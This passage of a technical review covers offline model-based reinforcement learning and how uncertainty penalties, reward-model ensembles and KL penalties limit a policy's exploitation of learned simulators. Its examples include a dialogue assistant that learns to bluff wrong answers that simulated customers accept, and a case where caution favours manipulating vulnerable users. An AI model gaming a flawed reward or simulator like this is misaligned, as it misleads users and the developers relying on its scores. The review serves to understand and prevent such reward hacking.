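MOPO begins with an ensemble, a set of networks that all learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. For each state and action, every network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and the reward. Training then repeats these steps:

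1. Pick a state from the recorded data and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Pick one network at random and draw the next state and reward from its prediction.
3. Subtract $\lambda u$ from the reward, where $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts.
4. Continue from the new state for a few steps, and store the results.
5. Update the policy on a mixture of stored and recorded experience.

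This $u$ doesn't measure disagreement between the networks. Suppose three networks predict that a joint will turn by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a less familiar state they predict 0, 3 and 6 degrees, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. MOPO's $u$ is 0.5 in both cases, although the networks clearly don't know what will happen in the second. The largest difference between two networks, which MOReL uses, rises from 0.2 to 6. A third option, the ensemble standard deviation, combines the average predicted variance with the variance of the means:

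$$u=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\operatorname{Var}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N)}$$

It rises from 0.51 to 2.5. The differences are smaller in real ensembles than in this example, because the networks usually also predict larger standard deviations in unfamiliar states.

### MOReL and COMBO

MOReL divides the world into known and unknown parts. If the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to a state called HALT, which the policy can't leave and which carries a large negative reward. Below the threshold there is no penalty. MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL allows no return after even one step into the unknown part. Kidambi and colleagues found that learning with HALT was stable and that the policy's score in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real score.

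*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in uncertain states, but gives a reward of zero from then on. This is a milder deterrent, and it works only if the expected return from continuing is positive.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. COMBO fits this function by minimising

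$$\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixture}}\big[(Q-\text{target})^2\big]$$

The last term is ordinary learning, in which the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The term with $\beta$ lowers values for behaviour that appears in the model's rollouts and raises them for behaviour in the recorded data. If the values were stored in a table, each entry would fall below its target by $\beta$ times the frequency in the rollouts minus the frequency in the data, divided by the frequency in the mixture. An action that makes up 30% of the rollouts, 10% of the data and 20% of the mixture would lose $\beta$, while an action equally common in the rollouts and the data would lose nothing.

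COMBO needs no estimate of where the model is wrong, but it also lowers the value of new behaviour that the model predicts correctly. In the tests, the benefit outweighed this drawback. In one task, the recorded data came from a robot arm that had learned to open a door, and the new policy had to close it. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and MOReL 42.9%.

### What happens without the penalty

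Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested MOPO with different penalties on four tasks. In the two D4RL tasks, the robot had to do what the recorded robots had been doing. In the other two, the goal changed. The half-cheetah's data showed it running, but the reward was now for jumping as well, and a four-legged "ant" that had run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The figures are average returns, with standard deviations between runs:

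| Penalty | Half-cheetah, same goal | Walker, same goal | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, new angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

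The penalty matters most when the policy has to act differently from the recorded behaviour. When the goal stayed the same, removing the penalty did not change the half-cheetah's average, and the walker's loss was within the variation between runs. When the goal changed, training without a penalty failed completely with the ant. With the half-cheetah, results varied so much that some runs must have gone well and others very badly.

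In the last row, $u$ is perfect because it is the model's actual error, calculated with the physics simulator. It did about 9% better than the estimated $u$ on the half-cheetah's original task and slightly worse on jumping, so better uncertainty estimates would not have improved MOPO much on these two tasks.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggested that a main reason MOPO scored lower than COMBO was its inaccurate uncertainty estimate, $u$. They plotted $u$ against the true error on the jumping and ant tasks and found that it predicted the error poorly. But even when MOPO used the true error, it reached only 3,819 on jumping, compared with COMBO's 5,309. Something else must therefore account for much of COMBO's lead, perhaps the way it learns values or the choice of $\lambda$.

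A penalty also can't supply missing knowledge. The best return in the ant's data was 2,312. At 30 degrees the ant exceeded that with a return of 2,531, but at 45 degrees it fell short. At 60 degrees its return was 841, less than half the best in the data, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

### Do the penalties track real errors?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six penalties with the model's true error in predicting the next state. They first tested each model on data from policies other than the one that produced its training data. This is a fair test on unfamiliar data, but those policies had not been selected for exploiting the model.

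For a harder test, they trained policies in the model for 500 rounds with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each step of these policies' rollouts in the physics simulator to see how far the prediction had been from the truth. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the penalty puts the errors in perfect order of size and 0 means that it is useless:

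| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other policies | Half-cheetah, exploitation | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

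With the half-cheetah, but not the hopper, all three of the better penalties became much less accurate on the data that matter most for preventing exploitation. A developer who validated a penalty only on other policies' data could therefore overestimate how well it would work during training.

The optimizer's curse gives a general reason to expect this decline, because it applies to the model and the penalty together. If the model overrates a step by $e$, the policy's penalised reward is the true reward plus $e-\lambda u$. Training then favours steps where $e$ is large and $u$ is too small for the penalty to correct the error.

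Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detected unusually large errors. The ensemble standard deviation gave a step from the worst 1% a higher penalty than an ordinary step about 93% of the time. But because these bad steps were so rare, most of the steps it flagged were false positives, and its average precision was only 0.25. A hard cut-off like MOReL's would either miss some of the worst errors or reject many accurate predictions.

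The better penalties were less accurate at detecting how far a step was from the recorded data. This is partly an advantage, because a model can predict correctly outside that data, and a penalty based on error lets the policy go there.

### When every network makes the same mistake

MOPO's guarantee holds only if $u$ is at least as large as the model's error everywhere. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that neither predicted standard deviations nor disagreement between networks can ensure this. The networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same records, so they can all make the same error. If every network predicted that customers accept 60% of wrong answers, their disagreement about Bluff would be zero, so Bluff would keep its score of 0.76 and training would select it.

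The usual reply is that a penalty can work without being an upper bound on the model's error, as long as it is larger where the error is larger. The half-cheetah and ant tests support this, but they show only that the penalty offset enough errors on those tasks. A policy can still exploit the model if a single error raises the predicted reward by more than the penalty.

Adding networks doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lu and colleagues found that the best number of networks depended on the robot, the data and the penalty, and that a larger ensemble sometimes tracked errors less well. Adding networks also changes the size of some penalties. MOPO's penalty uses the largest of the networks' standard deviations, and the largest of ten numbers tends to exceed the largest of five, so a $\lambda$ that works with five networks may be too strict with ten. The ensemble standard deviation changes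 much less as networks are added.

### Choosing λ without real trials

Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the penalty type, the penalty weight $\lambda$, the number of networks and the rollout length separately for each of the 12 D4RL tasks. In their own runs, MOPO averaged 34.2 with its original settings and 65.2 with the new ones. On one hopper dataset, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The search changed all four settings at once, so the gain isn't due to $\lambda$ alone.

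The best settings varied widely across tasks. For the six tasks where the search selected the ensemble standard deviation, the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 and the best number of networks ranged from 6 to 13. The original MOPO search had mostly tried only 1 and 5 for $\lambda$.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including MOPO and MOReL, commonly chose their settings through trials in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Such trials are far more expensive with people than with a robot in a physics simulator.

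Two methods reduce the need for trials:

- COMBO tries a small set of values for $\beta$ and its other main settings, and keeps the combination that assigns the lowest values to the model's rollouts relative to the recorded data. This requires no new experience, but Yu, Kumar and colleagues say they still lack a rule that yields one setting for every dataset.
- Lu and colleagues had the algorithm adjust $\lambda$ during training to keep the penalty near a fixed target. With the same target for all 12 tasks, the average score was 49.0, well above the 34.2 for MOPO's original settings but also well below the 65.2 for separate tuning.

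The difference between 49.0 and 65.2 roughly measures how much separate tuning helped. Even 49.0 is slightly favourable, because the team chose its general approach after studying two of the benchmark's three robots.

### What caution can cost

An uncertainty penalty discourages a policy from choosing untried options, whether they are good or bad. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-lever machine. The training data contain only pulls of the first lever, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data differ about ten times as much for the second lever as for the first. With a large enough penalty weight $\lambda$, the policy always pulls the first lever, however good the second one is.

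Suppose a policy has 100 pulls and the first lever pays half the time. If the second lever pays 90% of the time, a policy that never tries it misses about 40 payouts. If the second lever pays only 10% of the time, ten test pulls lose about four payouts. Testing is worthwhile here, as long as bad outcomes do little harm and the policy can change course after seeing them. If a single bad outcome could do serious harm, the penalised policy would be more sensible.

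In MOPO's own results, the penalty may have hurt performance on a hopper dataset that included expert behaviour. MOPO scored 23.7, while MBPO, the method it builds on, scored 56.0 without a penalty, though MBPO's scores varied widely between runs. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9, so a developer with good records should try imitation before anything more complicated.

### Avoiding bad outcomes of every kind

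*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) replaces the penalty with pessimistic sampling. Its algorithm, 1R2R, draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes the worse ones more likely in the rollout. One version keeps only a fixed share of the candidates, the worst ones. With ten candidates and a share of 20%, the rollout continues from one of the worst two. The policy loses little when the networks agree and the outcome is predictable, because those two are then much like the other eight. When the networks disagree, the policy learns to act as if the worst predictions will come true.

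The ensemble and the pessimism both mattered. When the researchers removed either one, training became unstable on some of the D4RL datasets.

The algorithm also avoids outcomes that would stay uncertain however much data it had. In one test, the policy must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate changes at random. The version above averaged 64.0 in its worst 10% of attempts, compared with 31.4 when Rigter and colleagues removed the pessimism, but its average over all attempts was lower, at 78.8 against 99.7. A version with a single network, and so no disagreement to measure, still averaged 61.3 in its worst 10% of attempts, so most of the protection came from avoiding real randomness rather than gaps in the data.

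That may be the right choice for someone exchanging their savings. But if the aim is only to prevent exploitation, it needlessly penalises options that the model represents accurately. The standard D4RL tasks barely test this difference because their robots respond to the same action in the same way every time. Rigter and colleagues found that one algorithm that did well on those tasks did very badly once they added randomness, and they warn against relying on predictable benchmarks. Their warning matters for dialogue because users can respond to the same action in different ways.

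### Bayesian methods and results in 2025–2026

A Bayesian method treats each network in the ensemble as a hypothesis about the real environment and updates the probability, or weight, of each as evidence arrives. If two networks start with equal weight, and an event occurs that one gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, their weights become 80% and 20%. The policy can then adapt to the network that has predicted best so far.

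*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines this updating with a search through possible future actions. In the January 2026 version of the paper, adjusting the weights made predictions more accurate on 10 of the 12 D4RL tasks. The method still needs a penalty, because every network may be wrong in the same region. The penalty is based on how much the networks disagree about the total future reward rather than the next state, so disagreements that don't affect the reward aren't penalized. Removing the penalty lowered the average score.

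Average D4RL scores show how far the field has moved since the first of these methods:

| Method | Year | Protection against model errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model without a penalty (MBPO) | 2020 | None | 23.5 |
| Copying recorded actions | 2020 | No model | 25.1 |
| MOPO | 2020 | Predicted standard deviation | 36.7 |
| MOReL | 2020 | Ends the rollout where networks disagree | 64.4 |
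| COMBO | 2021 | Lowers values on rollouts | 66.8 |
| MOPO with settings from Lu and colleagues | 2021 | Usually the ensemble standard deviation | 65.2 |
| Bayesian weights, search and penalty | 2026 | Disagreement about future reward | 80.3 |

The scores from 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, and they aren't strictly comparable. According to Lu and colleagues, MOReL used a later version of the benchmark, whose recorded behaviour was better than in the version they used. MOPO's low score is also partly due to its settings, since the retuned version scored higher.

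Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested their method on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, a task with a lot of randomness. Its average score was −20.6, where zero would be perfect, compared with −71.0 for the approach of Lu and colleagues. The test used another learned model in place of the real reactor, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on the actual machine.

Ni and colleagues go further and remove the penalty. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, picks one network for each rollout and gives the policy a memory of earlier steps, so the policy learns to work out which version of the world it is in and act accordingly. For example, it would test the second lever and keep pulling it if the rewards were high. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious algorithms and set new best scores on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the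 recorded behaviour was poor, where caution limits a policy most.

NEUBAY still measures how much its networks disagree and cuts off a rollout when the disagreement gets too large, so these results don't show that developers can ignore uncertainty. Its policy also has to try actions in the real environment before it can adapt, which exposes the people interacting with it at the time to some of its mistakes.

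## Can uncertainty penalties work when the simulated user speaks in sentences?

Uncertainty penalties can in principle work when the simulated user speaks in sentences, but nobody seems to have tested this. Suh and colleagues propose uncertainty-aware simulators in an appendix, as future work. Phan and colleagues train their assistants to maximise expected reward against a single frozen simulator, with no term for uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from ensembles of reward models, networks that predict how much people will like a reply. These ensembles reduced exploitation, but did not prevent it when all the members shared the same error.

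### Four simulators instead of one

Suppose the online shop replaces its one simulated customer with four, which accept wrong answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Ask still succeeds 70% of the time with each of them. Bluff's scores are

$$0.4+0.6q=0.94,\;0.82,\;0.70,\;0.58$$

The average is 0.76, as before, so training on the average still favours Bluff. But the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.134. If the developer subtracts $\lambda$ times this figure, Ask wins when

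$$0.76-0.134\lambda<0.70,\quad\text{that is, when }\lambda>0.45$$

All four simulators overrate Bluff, whose true score of 0.46 is lower than even the strictest simulator's score for it. The penalty still works because the simulators' scores vary more for Bluff than for the reply they score correctly.

No value of $\lambda$ would help if all four shared the original simulator's acceptance rate of 0.6, because they would never disagree. If they disagreed only slightly, with acceptance rates of 0.65, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2.8, and a penalty that strict might also rule out many useful replies.

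### What counts as disagreement?

When an ensemble predicts the angle of a robot's joint, the developer can subtract one prediction from another to measure how much they disagree. Sentences are harder to compare. One simulated customer might write "No, that's the wrong size" and another "nope, not what I asked for". Both reject the answer, but they share almost no words. A penalty based on exact wording would be large nearly everywhere and would mostly measure style. The variance of log-likelihoods, the robot penalty closest to this idea, also tracked the model's errors poorly. Lu and colleagues think this is because likelihoods are very sensitive to small differences between the predicted distributions.

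There are at least four things a developer could compare:

| Compare | Method | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Check how probable each simulator finds the same message | Differences in style look like uncertainty |
| Meaning | Sort sampled messages into groups that mean the same thing, then compare how often each group occurs | The model that sorts them can make mistakes, and harmless differences still count |
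| Decision | Count how often each simulated user accepts, corrects the assistant or leaves | Details that matter later, such as a missing order number, don't count |
| Predicted return | Finish the conversation with each simulator and compare average rewards | It takes many rollouts |

Predicted return suits the purpose best, because a disagreement that never affects the reward can't mislead training. The figure of 0.134 measures disagreement in predicted return. But estimating predicted return takes many conversations. With 16 per simulator, an acceptance rate near 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.11, so four identical simulators would seem to disagree almost as much as the four in the example do. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 400 conversations per simulator, and that covers only one kind of reply in one situation.

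Comparing decisions takes less computation, because one simulator can write the customer's message and continue the conversation while the others only estimate how likely the customer is to accept, correct or leave at that point. This seems the most practical place to start, at least for tasks where a few decisions determine the outcome.

### Leaving room for real differences between people

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a June 2026 survey of simulated environments for language-model agents, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes users as stochastic, driven by their preferences and unclear about what they want. A penalty should leave that variation alone and apply only where the simulators lack knowledge. For a reward of 0 or 1, the total variance splits neatly into the average variance within each simulator and the variance between simulators:

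$$\text{Ask: }0.210=0.210+0\qquad\text{Bluff: }0.182=0.164+0.018$$

Only the last number in each sum reflects gaps in what the simulators have learned. If the developer used the total by mistake, the penalty would be $0.458\lambda$ for Ask and $0.427\lambda$ for Bluff, and Bluff's lead would grow. The ensemble standard deviation, which worked best in Lu and colleagues' robot tests, combines the two kinds of variance in the same way. Combining them did little harm on those predictable tasks, but it could make exploitation worse in dialogue.

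In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, one by disagreement within an ensemble and the other by disagreement among human annotators, then combines them into a single filter that adjusts how much the reward counts. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% on simple decision problems and simulated robots, but these tests did not involve language. For dialogue, a developer might prefer to keep the two measures separate, since disagreement among annotators can simply mean that people want different things.

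The split also fails if each simulator represents a different kind of customer. Suppose a detailed reply scores 0.95 with beginners and 0.65 with experts, while a bland one scores 0.64 with both. The detailed reply is better for both groups, but its average is 0.80 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so with $\lambda=1.5$ its penalised score is 0.575 and training picks the bland reply. To avoid this, the developer needs several simulators of each group and should measure disagreement only within each group.

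### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so an ensemble of the best available models may be less varied than it looks.

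The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A short calculation shows how much this limits an ensemble. If each simulator's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging $N$ simulators leaves an error with standard deviation

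$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. This task is closer to predicting a user's reaction than answering a factual question is. For average models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Averaging four simulators would halve the error if their errors were independent, but with this correlation it leaves 86% of the error, and averaging any number leaves at least 81%. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

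Results with simulated users are mixed. In Phan and colleagues' study, the three leading models all challenged a false claim about commas that the real English learner had accepted. Because the models agreed, a penalty based on disagreement between their decisions would have been zero. By contrast, the general-purpose models that played customers in the *TRACER* study differed so much in how often they left their contact details that a developer would easily notice the disagreement.

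Simulators can also disagree because one of them has an odd habit. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together, which would suggest a shared gap in knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model. A similar habit in one simulator could raise the uncertainty penalty without providing any information about real users.

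### What ensembles of reward models achieved

To train an assistant on human preferences, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant to score well with the reward model. The assistant can exploit the reward model's errors much as it can exploit a simulator's.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in an artificial setting where a large reward model stood in for people. They trained five small reward models on its choices, with different random seeds, and flipped a quarter of the choices in some experiments to imitate human inconsistency. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Using the ensemble instead of a single small model improved the large model's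 rating of the chosen answers by about 30%, or about 75% with the flipped choices. When choices were flipped, averaging the five scores still allowed some exploitation, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average prevented it.

Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the team also added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

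Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they disagreed more as training changed the assistant, especially if they came from different original models. This let the team compare two kinds of ensemble on a task that involved summarising Reddit posts. In each case, the reward model or ensemble picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the result with the starting model's summary:

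| Source of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuned from the same original model | 87.3% |
| Five from separately trained original models | 90.0% |

Fine-tuning the same model several times gave less than half of the benefit. This is a concern for user simulators because repeated fine-tuning is also the least compute-intensive way to build an ensemble of them. Five copies of Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, trained with different seeds, would share the underlying model's tendencies and the gaps in the logs.

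Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with one of these ensembles, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models rewarded the change, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, which an assistant can learn to produce during reinforcement learning.

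In later work on reward models, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on one shared network did about as well as three complete reward models while requiring less computation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that training on the average of $n$ reward models approaches training on the average of all the reward models that the same process could produce, with the difference shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The assistant approaches the ideal one if the models' errors cancel out, but if the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the assistant closer to that bias.

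User simulators are probably harder to protect than reward models, because a simulator's error changes the next message and therefore the rest of the conversation, while a reward model's error changes one score. An ensemble of simulators also doesn't protect against errors in a judge that all of them use.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many developers already use a simpler form of caution. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers the reward for replies that the trained assistant gives more often than the starting model would:

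$$r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a\mid s)}$$

If the shop's starting assistant bluffs 10% of the time, the best policy under this penalty has odds of bluffing equal to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.06/\beta}$$

The assistant bluffs 17% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, 69% with $\beta=0.02$, and 98% with $\beta=0.01$. The penalty limits bluffing without identifying the simulator's error. It would equally restrict another reply that really helped 76% of customers, if the starting assistant also used that reply 10% of the time. If the starting assistant already bluffed most of the time, the penalty would help keep it bluffing.

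A weaker penalty makes simulator errors much more harmful. Bluff's simulated score is 0.30 too high, which multiplies the odds of bluffing by $e^{0.30/\beta}$, or about 20 when $\beta=0.1$ and about 400 when $\beta=0.05$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this result for reward models, in which the harm grows exponentially with the error and with $1/\beta$.

KL penalties and ensembles work well together. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop exploitation, which noticeably reduced performance. When they used an ensemble with a cautious rule, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

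A further weakness of a KL penalty with simulated users is that it keeps the assistant close to its own starting model, not to the assistants in the simulator's training data. A simulator fitted to conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could therefore be unreliable with a different assistant from the first step of training. Staying close early on can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that, in reasoning models, more cautious training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when the models later trained on their own new answers.

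Qian and colleagues left the KL penalty out of UserRL to encourage exploration. In their tests, the trained models could do better with real users than with simulated ones, and the researchers attribute this to people's cooperative guidance. UserRL's fixed rules for checking tasks may have helped too, because they give an assistant less to exploit than a judge's assessment would.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a method between the KL penalty and an ensemble. It represents each reply as a list of numbers inside the reward model and penalises replies whose numbers are far from those of the starting model's replies. The penalty is larger when a reply differs in a direction where the starting model's replies vary little. This can flag an unfamiliar reply even if every member of an ensemble would approve of it, which is the case Eisenstein and colleagues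 found ensembles miss. But it can still discourage a good reply that is unfamiliar.

### Average, penalise or prepare for the worst?

A developer with several simulators has to turn their scores into one reward. The three usual rules protect against different errors:

| Rule | Bluff's score | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | Tricks that work on only a few simulators | Fails if most simulators overrate a reply |
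| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.63 | Replies on which the simulators disagree | Misses shared errors and discourages some good replies |
| Lowest score | 0.58 | Overrating by all but one simulator | One bad simulator can control training |

Averaging the simulators' scores is enough to stop some tricks. If a certain phrase scores 1.0 with one simulator and 0.5 with the other three, its average is 0.625 and Ask scores higher. Using the lowest score protects against more of them, but if the developer adds a fifth simulator that penalizes questions heavily, Ask's lowest score could fall to 0.2. Training will then choose Bluff unless that simulator also gives Bluff a very low score.

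Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are related to one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\eta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-r_i/\eta}\Big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the level of caution. The formula gives the average score when $\eta$ is very large and approaches the lowest score as $\eta$ approaches zero. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, Bluff scores 0.684 and Ask wins. The formula can never give a score below that of the strictest simulator, whereas a variance penalty can if its weight is too large.

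An uncertainty penalty still needs an ensemble with enough members to measure the spread of their scores. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimate from five members is typically off by about 71%. They also explain that using the lowest score can do worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members are alike, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, because it discards every score but one.

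None of these rules corrects a bad reward, and caution can increase the harm it causes. In the example of the vulnerable 2% who reward harmful encouragement, targeting them raised the average rating by only 0.012 but raised the lowest group's rating from 0.3 to 0.8. A rule meant to protect the worst-off users would therefore favor manipulating them much more strongly than a rule based on the average.

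Varying personas is a form of averaging, similar to domain randomisation in robotics, in which roboticists vary properties such as friction during training so that the robot doesn't depend on one exact setting. But random personas made little difference in Suh and colleagues' experiments. When both simulators started from real opening messages, the assistant trained with random personas won 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. A single instruction to be impatient may change a simulated user's tone without changing how it reacts to a mistake.

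*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success. It searches for programs that generate personas and keeps a varied collection rather than settling on one type of user. Assistants trained with these personas succeeded more often with real people. Participants found the personas largely human-like, so greater realism may explain part of the gain.

Training with varied simulated users can still fail if those users aren't realistic. Suh and colleagues point to research on cooperative games in which agents trained with a varied population of other agents settled on conventions that didn't work with people. In one game, training with a model that imitated human players produced an agent that could cooperate with people.

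No published study seems to have compared the three rules on the same set of user simulators. A useful test would build simulators from several unrelated language models, train one assistant with each rule, and have people use the assistants. It should also measure whether the simulators disagree more about the replies they get wrong, because a penalty on disagreement can work only if they do.

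## How long should simulated conversations run?

A simulated conversation should run long enough for the effects of each reply to show up in the score, which often means letting it finish. Robotics researchers usually stop rollouts early, before the learned model's errors build up. But scoring a shortened rollout requires a reliable estimate of what would have happened next, which dialogue training usually lacks. Researchers have barely tested rollout length with simulated users, though they have tested it thoroughly with simulated robots.

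### Branched rollouts

In standard robot benchmarks, one attempt can last 1,000 steps, and a learned model that had to predict them all would drift far from reality. A branched rollout avoids this by starting from a state in the real data. If the recordings show the hopper in mid-air at step 600, training can start from that exact position, let the current policy act in the learned model for five steps, and stop. The model never has to predict the first 600 steps. A value function, which estimates total future reward, stands in for everything after the cut. With $k$ simulated steps, the estimated return is

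$$\hat r_1+\gamma\hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k+\gamma^kV(\hat s_k)$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat s$ are the model's predicted rewards and states, and $V$ is the value function.

Janner, Fu and colleagues built the algorithm MBPO around this idea in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO keeps collecting real experience as it trains, so it isn't an offline method, but MOPO and many later offline methods build on it. As *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out, the data in such methods determine both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts start.

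Janner and colleagues also proved a limit on how far branched rollouts can mislead. With two of its terms combined, it reads

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{branch}}(\pi)-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\varepsilon_m\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error per step in the situations the new policy produces. The term with $\gamma^k$ arises because rollouts start from states the old policy reached, and it shrinks in longer rollouts because the new policy has more time to move away from those states. The term with $k$ grows with rollout length because every simulated step adds model error.

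Adding one more step reduces the shrinking term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ and increases the growing one by $\varepsilon_m$, so it helps only while $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi>\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy change of 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. A small mistake in estimating the model's error can therefore change the best length a lot.

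Another version of the bound uses the model's error on the old policy's data and adds twice the policy change to allow for unfamiliar situations. Each extra step then always does more harm than good, so the best length is zero, meaning the developer shouldn't use the model at all. Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic. They measured a model's error as the policy changed and found that it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. Neither version of the bound includes errors in the value function, which turned out to matter.

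In tests on the hopper, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but policies trained on 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

The team also looked for exploitation and found little. The trained hopper policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real performance. The researchers attribute this to the short rollouts, but MBPO also used an ensemble and retrained its model on new experience, which may also have helped.

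### Evidence against "shorter is safer"

The case for short rollouts is weaker in offline learning. Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to tune MOPO for each task, allowing rollouts of up to 50 steps, whereas the original method had used one or five. The tuned rollouts were at least 37 steps long for six of the 12 tasks and shorter than ten for only three. The configuration that scored 49.0 with the same settings on every task used 20 steps.

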